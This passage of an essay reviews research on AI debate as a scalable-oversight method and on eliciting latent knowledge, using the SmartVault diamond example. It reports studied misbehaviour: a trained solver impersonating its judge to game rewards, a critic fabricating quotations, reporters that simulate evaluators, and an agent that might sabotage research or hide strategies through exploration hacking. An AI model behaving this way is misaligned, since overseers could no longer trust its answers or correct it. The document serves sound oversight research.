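The two small changes could easily be due to chance. The first gain of 14 points shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, and they consider the smaller figure more reliable.

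The last two columns come from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. They suggest why debate failed for two pairs. In those pairs, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, mostly stopped checking solutions when a critic joined in and instead summarized what each side had said. The critic was also no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better at this than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims. Because both conditions failed in the same two of the five pairs, the experiment can't show which matters more.

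Where debate helped, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's, so the judge seems to have picked up the critic's information and added little to it. Approving a wrong solution is the kind of mistake that would lose the owner her diamond, and most of the benefit came from making that mistake less often. The share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 points.

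*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal updated in June 2026, adds mathematics problems and describes the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of ability in the judge. That ability can't simply be skill at the task, because Gemini 3 Flash solved only an eighth of the puzzles by itself and still gained from the debates.

### Training debaters against a judge they can fool

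Those debaters had not trained against their judges. Such training may teach debaters to tell the truth or to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its reward. The model played both Alice, who solved the problems, and Bob, who argued that her solutions were wrong. Here too the judge saw everything. The model was slightly worse than the judge at the problems at first but soon became better.

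When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to write passages that impersonated the judge or another commentator. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such passages. The judge wrote shorter evaluations, down from 3,000 words to 500, and approved more and more wrong answers. Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined.

With Bob as critic, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%. The two-point gain from adding Bob is small, but the stability is useful because developers who lack the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

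Bob also learned to fool the judge. In early runs without a word limit, he won on almost every problem by writing at great length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left him less room to explain a subtle mistake. When the researchers weakened the judge by taking away its private reasoning, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solutions. In a similar experiment the same year, Wells and colleagues also found that the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

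In a further test, Kenton and his coauthors used the true answers to train Bob. He learned to classify solutions accurately when they rewarded him for that, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the true verdict. So Bob may know that a solution is wrong but be unable to convince the judge, even in mathematics, where they share all the concepts. Explaining an unfamiliar concept would probably take him more than 150 words, and a longer limit would give him more room to mislead.

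### When the experts agree with each other

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, gave the judge harder questions, from graduate-level science and other expert subjects. They used pairs of strong models, such as GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and kept 620 questions on which exactly one of the two was right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, which reasoned less well and knew less than the experts. On average, the judges chose the right answer this often:

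| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A five-turn debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from the two experts | 57.0% |
| A discussion in which the experts tried to agree | 62.1% |

One of the two experts was always right, so a judge who picked between them at random would have scored 50%. The debates therefore helped these judges no more than a list of the two candidate answers would have. Reading the experts' separate arguments helped them more than the debates did.

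In the cooperative discussions, the experts looked for the point on which their disagreement depended, and each could adopt the other's answer. They agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini then accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. The 62.1% score therefore mostly measures how often the experts settled on the correct answer. A judge that always chose the stronger expert's answer in each pair would have scored 64.6%.

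Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are generally honest and follow instructions. If both experts behaved like human simulators, a judge who accepts every agreement would approve the theft. With stronger judges, debate did about three points better than cooperation, perhaps because those judges could learn from the disagreement.

### People who start with the wrong answer

Human judges may behave differently from small models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only funded exploratory research. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The judges saw the same claims as the debaters but knew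 less about the subject.

After a single debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while among people who heard from one consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement is evidence that debate can change the minds of people who are mistaken, but part of it reflects the debate group's low starting accuracy. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, which are small enough that the nine-point difference between the final scores could be chance.

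Judges who felt sure after a debate were more often right. In two of the experiments combined, 61% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 75% of roughly the most confident quarter. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. An owner could therefore ask several judges and hold back any verdict they were unsure about, though this would not correct a mistake they all make.

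Debate helped model judges less consistently than it helped people. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Many of the facts were probably in the models' training data, so the stronger models had little to learn from debate. Results with model judges therefore may not predict how people would do.

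### Stories the judge has not read

Debate has scored highest in older experiments that used difficult multiple-choice questions about long stories, where the judge didn't have the text. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer such questions. Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with human debaters who had read the story and human judges who hadn't. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Many errors in consultancy happened because the consultant hid relevant evidence that an opponent could have quoted.

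Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). After reading debates, human judges answered 88% of questions correctly, up from 60% without help, and weaker models answered 76% correctly, up from 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive also improved the judges' accuracy.

An earlier study, which Julian Michael describes in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, found the opposite trend for consultancy. But the model acting as judge agreed with the lone consultant about 90% of the time, so the comparison was not entirely fair. Arnesen, Rein and Michael therefore trained a better-calibrated judge for *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Training the debaters to win then raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while stronger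 consultants did not significantly improve it.

When the text is hidden from the judge, the honest debater has an easy way to win, by quoting the right sentence. When Khan and colleagues let the judge read the story, debate's advantage shrank. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, adding mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. When the judge's only disadvantage was weaker reasoning, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. It could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, or was the same model.

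### Wider gaps and longer arguments

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tested how oversight changes with the gap in ability by having weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games: a debate, the deception game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a war game. They measured ability in Elo points, which are used to rank chess players. A player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games out of eleven. When the stronger model led by 400 points, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in the debate game and at most 14% of the time in the others. Success fell further as the overseen system became stronger.

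Debate did better than the alternatives on these figures, but a method that fails almost half the time would be too unreliable to guard a diamond. An Elo gap also combines every reason why one model might beat another, so it could be 400 points whether or not the weaker model understood every word its opponent used.

The experiments also provide little evidence about long arguments. Irving told 80,000 Hours that people can debate for hours, while models lose accuracy after a few turns. The recent studies did not measure this decline directly, though some tested whether extra turns help. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, for the three pairs where debate helped, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues found that letting Alice reply to Bob helped only the weakened judge.

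Rebuttals might add nothing because one good objection is enough, or because the models argue badly after their opening arguments. These results fit both explanations. Either way, the experiments don't test the long chains of claims that would connect thousands of activations to a diamond.

### A judge without the concept

None of these studies tests whether debate can lead a judge to the right verdict when the question depends on a concept she lacks. The study with 507 people came closest, because many of them had probably never heard of mirror life. But the claims they judged were in ordinary English, and a sentence or two was enough to explain any new term. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves learned unfamiliar concepts, but without a debate.

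The visual puzzles resemble translation in one respect, since the rule that solves a puzzle may be new to the judge. If the proposer's rule gives the wrong result on a grid, the critic can point to that grid and the judge can check by applying the rule. The owner has no similar way to check as long as the thief's screen is fooling them.

High judge accuracy in debates about a story hidden from the judge is weak evidence that debate can translate unfamiliar concepts. A judge who reads the quotation "she hid the letter in the piano" already knows what a letter and a piano are, and only needs to learn where the letter was.

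### Checking an answer without seeing inside the model

The owner might not need the translation if she could check the model's answer directly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a person can rely on such checks. In their set-up, the person questions a single model, with no opponent, by repeatedly asking for a detail and checking it. She rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it after enough checks have passed.

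In one example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organizer lists every requirement, such as "Lee's two sessions don't overlap". She then picks requirements at random and checks each against the original records. If the schedule breaks any of the J requirements, each check has at least a 1/J chance of finding a violation, whatever the model says.

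Let q be the highest probability with which a false claim can pass one properly executed check, and let c be the lowest probability that the person executes the check correctly. In the worst case, her mistakes always let the claim through, so a false claim passes with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

She starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each success. If she accepts only when the score reaches 1/δ, the probability that she ever accepts a false claim is at most δ, even if the model adapts its answers to her questions. For example, to keep the chance of a false acceptance at or below 5%, she waits until the score reaches 20.

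One application is checking whether a matrix C is the product of two others, A and B. The person picks a random list x of zeros and ones and checks whether A(Bx) equals Cx, instead of multiplying A by B. A wrong product passes this check at most half the time, so q is 1/2. If she does each check correctly 99.15% of the time, q̄ is about 0.504, and a wrong product passes five checks with probability at most 0.504⁵, or about 3.3%. If the model also gives an adequate answer 99% of the time, she accepts a correct product with probability at least (0.99 × 0.9915)⁵, or about 91%.

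Zhang and his coauthors compare this with doing the whole multiplication once, which they assume a person gets right 93.8% of the time. That person could then accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time, which misses the 5% target. But the advantage depends on how hard they assume the tasks are. If the full multiplication were half as hard, it would also meet the target. They had no human participants. In simulations where a model played the checker, the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others.

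Random checks are also inefficient when a false claim has only one flaw. If a schedule breaks one of its 20 requirements, even a perfect checker needs 59 random checks to reach the 5% target, so she would do better to check each requirement once. Zhang and colleagues also let her follow up on suspicious details, provided she keeps asking random questions with a probability fixed in advance. She can count only the random questions' guaranteed chance of catching an error, so she may need many more rounds.

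The owner could use this method for claims about the predictor's arithmetic, since a wrong sum fails a suitable check with a known probability. For the claim that a pattern means "diamond", she would need a check that every false translation has a known chance of failing. If the pattern actually means "looks like a diamond on camera" and she tests it on random scenes from her labelled recordings, it passes every time, so q and q̄ are both 1. Each success multiplies her evidence score by 1, so the score is still 1 after a thousand successes.

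## Why correct verdicts do not guarantee a correct translator

Suppose developers hold a debate about each of 10,000 training scenes, and the judge reaches the right verdict every time. They then train a reporter to give the same answers from the predictor's internal states, because the owner can't hold a debate about every plan the vault's system considers. She also wants the reporter to be right about plans where a debate would mislead her.

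Let y(x) be the correct answer about scene x, and J(x) the judge's verdict after a debate. The loss of a reporter r is the average of ℓ(r(x), J(x)) over the training scenes, where ℓ measures how far an answer is from the verdict. A direct translator answers y(x). A verdict predictor, a human simulator that imitates a judge who has heard a debate, answers J(x). Since J(x) = y(x) on every training scene, the two reporters give the same answers on those scenes and have the same loss.

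Better debates, like better teaching, make the judge wrong about fewer scenes, but they don't give training a reason to prefer the direct translator.

### Eight maps that fit five verdicts

A small example shows how much the verdicts leave undetermined. Suppose the predictor has only three yes-or-no variables: whether the diamond is on the pedestal, whether a screen is showing the camera a picture of the diamond, and whether someone has rigged the scale under the pedestal to show the diamond's weight. These variables have 2³ = 8 possible states. A map to the human concept "the diamond is in the vault" assigns yes or no to each state, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible maps.

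Suppose also that after a debate the judge answers "yes" whenever the camera and the scale both indicate a diamond. The training scenes cover only the first five states.

| State | Diamond | Screen | Rigged scale | Training verdict | Direct translator | Verdict predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
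| 4 | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 5 | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | No | None | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | No | Yes | Yes | None | No | Yes |

Each verdict halves the number of maps that fit, from 256 to 128 and eventually to 8. Both reporters' maps are among those eight and differ only in state 8, where the thief has used both tricks. The number of maps left grows quickly with the size of the predictor. With ten variables there are 1,024 states, and verdicts on 1,000 of them still leave 2²⁴ maps, or about 17 million.

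However, training is more likely to find some of these maps than others. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites evidence that networks tend to fit simpler functions first, and that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels correct some of its mistakes. In the table, the direct translator needs only the first variable, while the verdict predictor needs all three, so a learner biased toward simple rules would pick the right map. But this works because the example gives the predictor a single variable for the diamond, which a real predictor may not have. Even where natural latents guarantee that a correct map exists, training on verdicts may not find it.

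### Honest answers and true answers

Friedl and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows show which variables influence which. Some variables describe the world, one is the agent's decision, and one is the reward that training tries to maximize. An arrow from a variable to the decision means the agent sees that variable before it decides. They use one diagram for the world as it is and another for the world as the agent believes it to be.

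An agent's answer y to a question about a variable Y is *truthful* if Y really has the value y. It is *honest* if the agent considers y the most probable value, given its observations o:

P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | o) for every other value y′,

where P_A is the probability according to the agent's own diagram.

Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen who are 99% accurate. If they wrongly report that a player is offside and he repeats this, he is honest but not truthful. A second referee has linesmen who never make mistakes, but he overrules a correct report because he thinks someone has bribed them. He is honest too, since he sincerely believes they were bribed.

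The first referee lacked information and the second had a bad model of the world. Friedl and colleagues show that if an agent's observations determine the answer and the agent is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. As an agent becomes more capable, its beliefs get closer to the real probabilities, until it gives the true value a probability above one half. This seems useful to developers, who can't see an agent's beliefs but can reward true answers wherever they can check them.

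The trouble comes from the evaluator, who rewards answers that match her own best guess. Friedl and colleagues allow the evaluator to be any mechanism, so it could be a judge who has heard a debate. If she makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the maximum reward is dishonest. Their impossibility theorem covers the more hopeful case, in which she makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator. The proof has four steps:

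1. Take two goals. One rewards the answer that is most probably true, and the other rewards the answer the evaluator would give.
2. In training the evaluator is always right, so both goals reward the same answers.
3. An agent that always pursues the second goal therefore earns the maximum reward in training, and the strategy may produce it.
4. In some situation outside training, the evaluator is wrong. The agent has an accurate picture of the world but gives her answer anyway.

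The theorem depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. It doesn't establish how likely training is to produce a simulator, and it doesn't cover a strategy that examines the agent's internal states and rejects simulators. Debaters who use interpretability tools don't automatically provide such a strategy. Their tools may help the judge reach the right verdict about the predictor, but if developers train the reporter only on her verdicts, they still select it by its answers.

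Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the agent share the same set of variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. The result therefore holds even when there is no ontology gap. The agent could understand "the diamond is in the vault" exactly as the owner does and still tell her what the judge would say. With an ontology gap, it may also be unclear what an honest answer would be if nothing in the agent's model corresponds to the question.

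### Other meanings for the same words

Philosophers knew long before ELK that evidence can fail to settle a translation. W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "attached rabbit parts" or "a brief stage of a rabbit". Pointing at more rabbits won't settle which, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts and rabbit stages.

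Hilary Putnam argued that we can swap the objects that words refer to without changing which sentences are true. Suppose the predictor has a pattern A for the diamond on the pedestal and a pattern B for an egg in the kitchen. The normal dictionary translates "diamond" as A and "egg" as B. A scrambled dictionary swaps the two, but it also makes "on the pedestal" apply to B and "in the kitchen" apply to A. Both dictionaries make "the diamond is on the pedestal" true and "the egg is on the pedestal" false, so more verdicts about where things are would not reveal the swap.

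Finding a dictionary that makes the judge's verdicts true is therefore not enough. A reporter could first predict her verdict and then construct an interpretation of the predictor's numbers that makes the verdict true. It would look like a translator because every answer would come with an interpretation of the predictor's internal state, but it would have chosen each interpretation to fit the answer.

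Interventions like Bob's scale test can rule out the more far-fetched dictionaries, because people already know what the video's pixels mean. Quine's kind of ambiguity is harder to remove, because the same test can't distinguish "diamond" from "a diamond or a fake of the same weight".

Sometimes the human concept is too imprecise to pick out one map. Until a French chemist distinguished them in 1863, people used the word "jade" for two minerals, now called jadeite and nephrite. An owner in 1800 who asked whether her jade was still in the vault might have cared a great deal if someone had replaced it with the other mineral, but she had no word for the difference. No number of correct verdicts from her time would show which mineral the map should count as jade. The most useful reporter would answer "yes" and warn her that the answer leaves out a distinction she might care about.

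### A guarantee that seems too strong

Automated ontology identification would use a set of cases that people can label to find the translation map. Suppose a procedure for doing this guaranteed that the reporter it produces never answers "yes" when the truth is "no" and correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the labelled set.

Developers could then run the procedure repeatedly, adding each new "yes" to the labelled cases. In the table, the first run might add state 6 and the second state 7. Only state 8 would be left, and the first guarantee requires the reporter to answer "no" there. The procedure would then have found the correct map, starting from five verdicts that fit eight different maps.

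This seems unlikely, because the same procedure would have to extend the concept to situations nobody has imagined, and how people extend a concept often depends on what they care about. An owner who wants the diamond her grandmother wore would not accept a perfect copy, but a manufacturer of drill bits would. It is hard to see how a few verdicts about ordinary thefts could contain information about such preferences.

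The table shows that a procedure using only the verdicts cannot meet both guarantees. It receives the same five verdicts whichever of the eight maps is correct. Half of the maps give "no" for each unlabelled state, so the procedure is certain to avoid a false "yes" only if it answers "no" in all three states, which breaks the second guarantee. To meet both, a procedure would have to rule out some maps in another way, for example by looking inside the predictor or by assuming that the correct map is simple.

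Learning a translation map may still be possible despite this. A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs also has endless rules that fit its labels, and it usually learns the intended one, though nothing guarantees that it will. Repeating the procedure doesn't create new information. A good enough learner could work out in one run any case that the original labels settle, and more runs won't help with the rest. Repetition also lets mistakes accumulate. If each new label has a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, a series of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one error.

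The owner may not need a complete map. She is looking for plans that clearly keep the diamond safe, so a reporter that answered "unclear" about perfect copies would still be useful. State 8, however, is a clear case, because the diamond is gone and the owner would agree if she could see behind the screen.

### Penalties on the wrong reporter

Christiano and colleagues look for ways to make training prefer the direct translator even when both reporters give the same answers. They consider several penalties and conclude that none is enough in the worst case.

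A penalty on complexity can favour the direct translator, which needs only the map, over the verdict predictor, which needs a model of how the judge reasons. But a more complicated predictor may need a longer map, while the judge stays the same. Suppose a model of the judge takes a million numbers to write down, and the map takes one number for every thousand in the predictor. The penalty then favours the direct translator until the predictor reaches a billion numbers, and the verdict predictor after that. The verdict predictor may not even need its own model of the judge if the predictor already models people to forecast what they will do.

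Developers could penalize computation instead. A direct translator can reuse the predictor's work, while a verdict predictor has to work out what the judge would conclude. Debate should add to the verdict predictor's work, since a long debate takes a lot of computation to simulate. But direct translation can also be slow. If the predictor stores the contents of a million cells, the direct translator may have to search them all for the diamond, while the verdict predictor may need only the camera, the scale and a rule of thumb about which arguments persuade the judge.

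Penalizing inconsistency has the same weakness as checking a proposed map for consistency. A judge who has fallen for a good trick usually believes a coherent story, so a reporter that copies her beliefs will be just as coherent.

Developers could also attach the reporter to a different predictor and penalize it if its answers were still good, because a verdict predictor that relies only on the video should work equally well with any predictor. But training might then produce a verdict predictor that detects whether it is attached to its original predictor and avoids the penalty by giving bad answers with any other.

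Even so, Christiano and colleagues thought that some of the simplest approaches to ELK were largely unexplored and could have a role in practice.

### Describing a better judge

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes that developers state in each training prompt how good the model's evaluator is. When they use the model, they describe a better evaluator than any it had in training and hope that it gives an answer that would satisfy that evaluator. For the vault, the training descriptions might be "a judge who has heard one round of debate" and "a judge who has heard five". The owner would then ask for an answer that would satisfy a judge who knew everything the predictor knows.

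In one experiment, the researchers trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on politically slanted writing with labels that described the slant. They then used a new label to request an unbiased perspective. The model treated opposing sides even-handedly in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels. The original model, before any training on the slanted data, scored 82.0%, so the labels recovered a little under half of the even-handedness lost when training without them.

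In the other experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct checked users' answers to one-digit additions. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and s points for accepting one. The value of s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt described it as the evaluator's suggestibility. When the researchers set the suggestibility in the prompt to 0%, a level outside the training range, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers. Without labels in training, it accepted 47.9%. The average covers widely varying results, because in three of the nine training runs the model never overcame its original tendency to agree with users.

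This is weaker evidence for eliciting latent knowledge than it may seem. Whenever s was below 1, the model got more reward for rejecting a wrong answer than for accepting it, so about half of the training range already rewarded the truth. The researchers could do that because they knew the sums. The model had to extrapolate from fairly strict evaluators to a very strict one, all of whom knew the right answer. The vault's owner would need a model to extrapolate from judges who don't know about a trick to one who does.

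According to the paper, a model might also treat the label only as a clue to how its developers really evaluate answers. Such a model might ignore a description of an evaluator who has never existed. If the owner asked it to satisfy a judge who knew everything, it might instead predict the verdict her usual judge would reach after an unusually long debate. The researchers expect, but are not sure, that models will take imaginary evaluators somewhat seriously.

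### Training that never stops

Economists have found ways to reward honesty without seeing what people believe. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to her. This works because the auctioneer really sells the object. Friedl and colleagues contrast this with ELK, where people want a trained system to answer questions honestly even if no reward depends on the answer.

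Developers could instead keep rewarding correct answers. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relies on training that continues for as long as the system is in use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one covers an AI agent that does AI research for a company in an offline datacentre. The agent might work for 12 hours and send out a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. The main danger in the sketch is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

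Their argument depends on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that fraction small while the agent is in use.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

To support the third claim, the developers would hold a debate about every answer and action, and regularly retrain the agent on the results. That way, they wouldn't have to trust that what the agent learned from old cases carries over to new ones. Buhl and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on what the agent believes, because they define honesty as giving correct answers, which Friedl and colleagues would call truthfulness.

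The setting must be low-stakes, so that a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. If one decision can cost at most L and the developers retrain after every k decisions, they can lose at most Lk before a correction, or $5,000 when L = $100 and k = 50. If the training objective is perfect, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, grows no faster than Lk√T, so four times as many decisions would only double the bound.

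The fourth claim needs more than a low average error rate. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 1% of them are bad on average, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. If the errors are independent, the agent will almost never make 30 in one run. But the average would also be 1% if the agent behaved perfectly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth. Buhl and colleagues make the pessimistic assumption that every error does as much harm as possible, and they want each run isolated so that the agent can't spread a plan across several runs. UK AISI, the British government institute where they did the work, adds in its own account that separate runs might coordinate anyway because they use the same underlying system.

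The first claim has a gap that nobody knows how to close. An agent might avoid trying certain strategies, such as raising a strong objection it wants to hide, so that training never rewards them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and list several ideas for detecting it, but they don't think anyone could make a strong safety case of this kind with current techniques.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes safety cases for AI alignment more broadly. Safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, while alignment researchers have mostly presented them as a way to justify a system after building it. Buhl and colleagues avoid part of this criticism because they wrote their sketch to find out what research is missing.

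The SmartVault is a high-stakes setting, because one bad plan loses the diamond and retraining afterwards won't bring it back. UK AISI accepts that the third and fourth claims fail in high-stakes settings, and hopes developers could apply debate and retraining to possible actions before the agent carries one out. This would suit the vault, where a search procedure already compares many plans. But it would also train the reporter on the judge's mistakes. If the search found a plan that led to state 8, the debate would end in a "yes", and further training on that verdict would push even a direct translator towards becoming a verdict predictor.

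### What the transcripts add

So far the reporter has learned only from verdicts, but a debate also records the reasons for them. In the table, a single general reason can rule out more maps than many verdicts do. Suppose a transcript shows that the answer depends only on the predictor's first variable. Only 4 of the 256 maps have this property: always yes, always no, yes when the variable is "yes", and yes when it is "no". The five verdicts then rule out three of these four, leaving the correct one.

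But a transcript might instead convince the judge that the answer depends only on what the camera and the scale indicate. Each can indicate a diamond or not, so there are four combinations and 2⁴ = 16 maps. The five training scenes include all four combinations, so the verdicts again leave just one map, but this time it is the verdict predictor's. Both reasons fit every verdict, so the rule that remains after using the transcripts depends on which reason the judge found convincing.

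Training the reporter to write both answers and transcripts would not solve the problem. If every transcript in training is correct, a reporter that gives its real reasons can produce the same text as one that predicts what the winning debater would say.

Transcripts are more useful for checking whether a debater uses terms consistently. Buhl and colleagues warn that a debater could define a term differently in different parts of an argument, and that a judge who sees only the final claim might not notice. In the vault, Alice might use "diamond" for the stone in one branch of her argument and for its image on camera in another. Unlike cross-examination, prover-estimator debate has no protection against this.

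Developers could require her to use one dictionary in every debate, and let Bob search all past transcripts for contradictions. This would stop her from inventing a new reading to suit each verdict. If a false dictionary had an even chance of surviving each debate, independently of the others, it would survive 20 debates about one time in a million. But a dictionary that translated "diamond" as "whatever the camera and the scale both indicate" would survive every debate about the first seven states. To expose it, Bob would need a debate about state 8, and the judge would have to believe him over both instruments.
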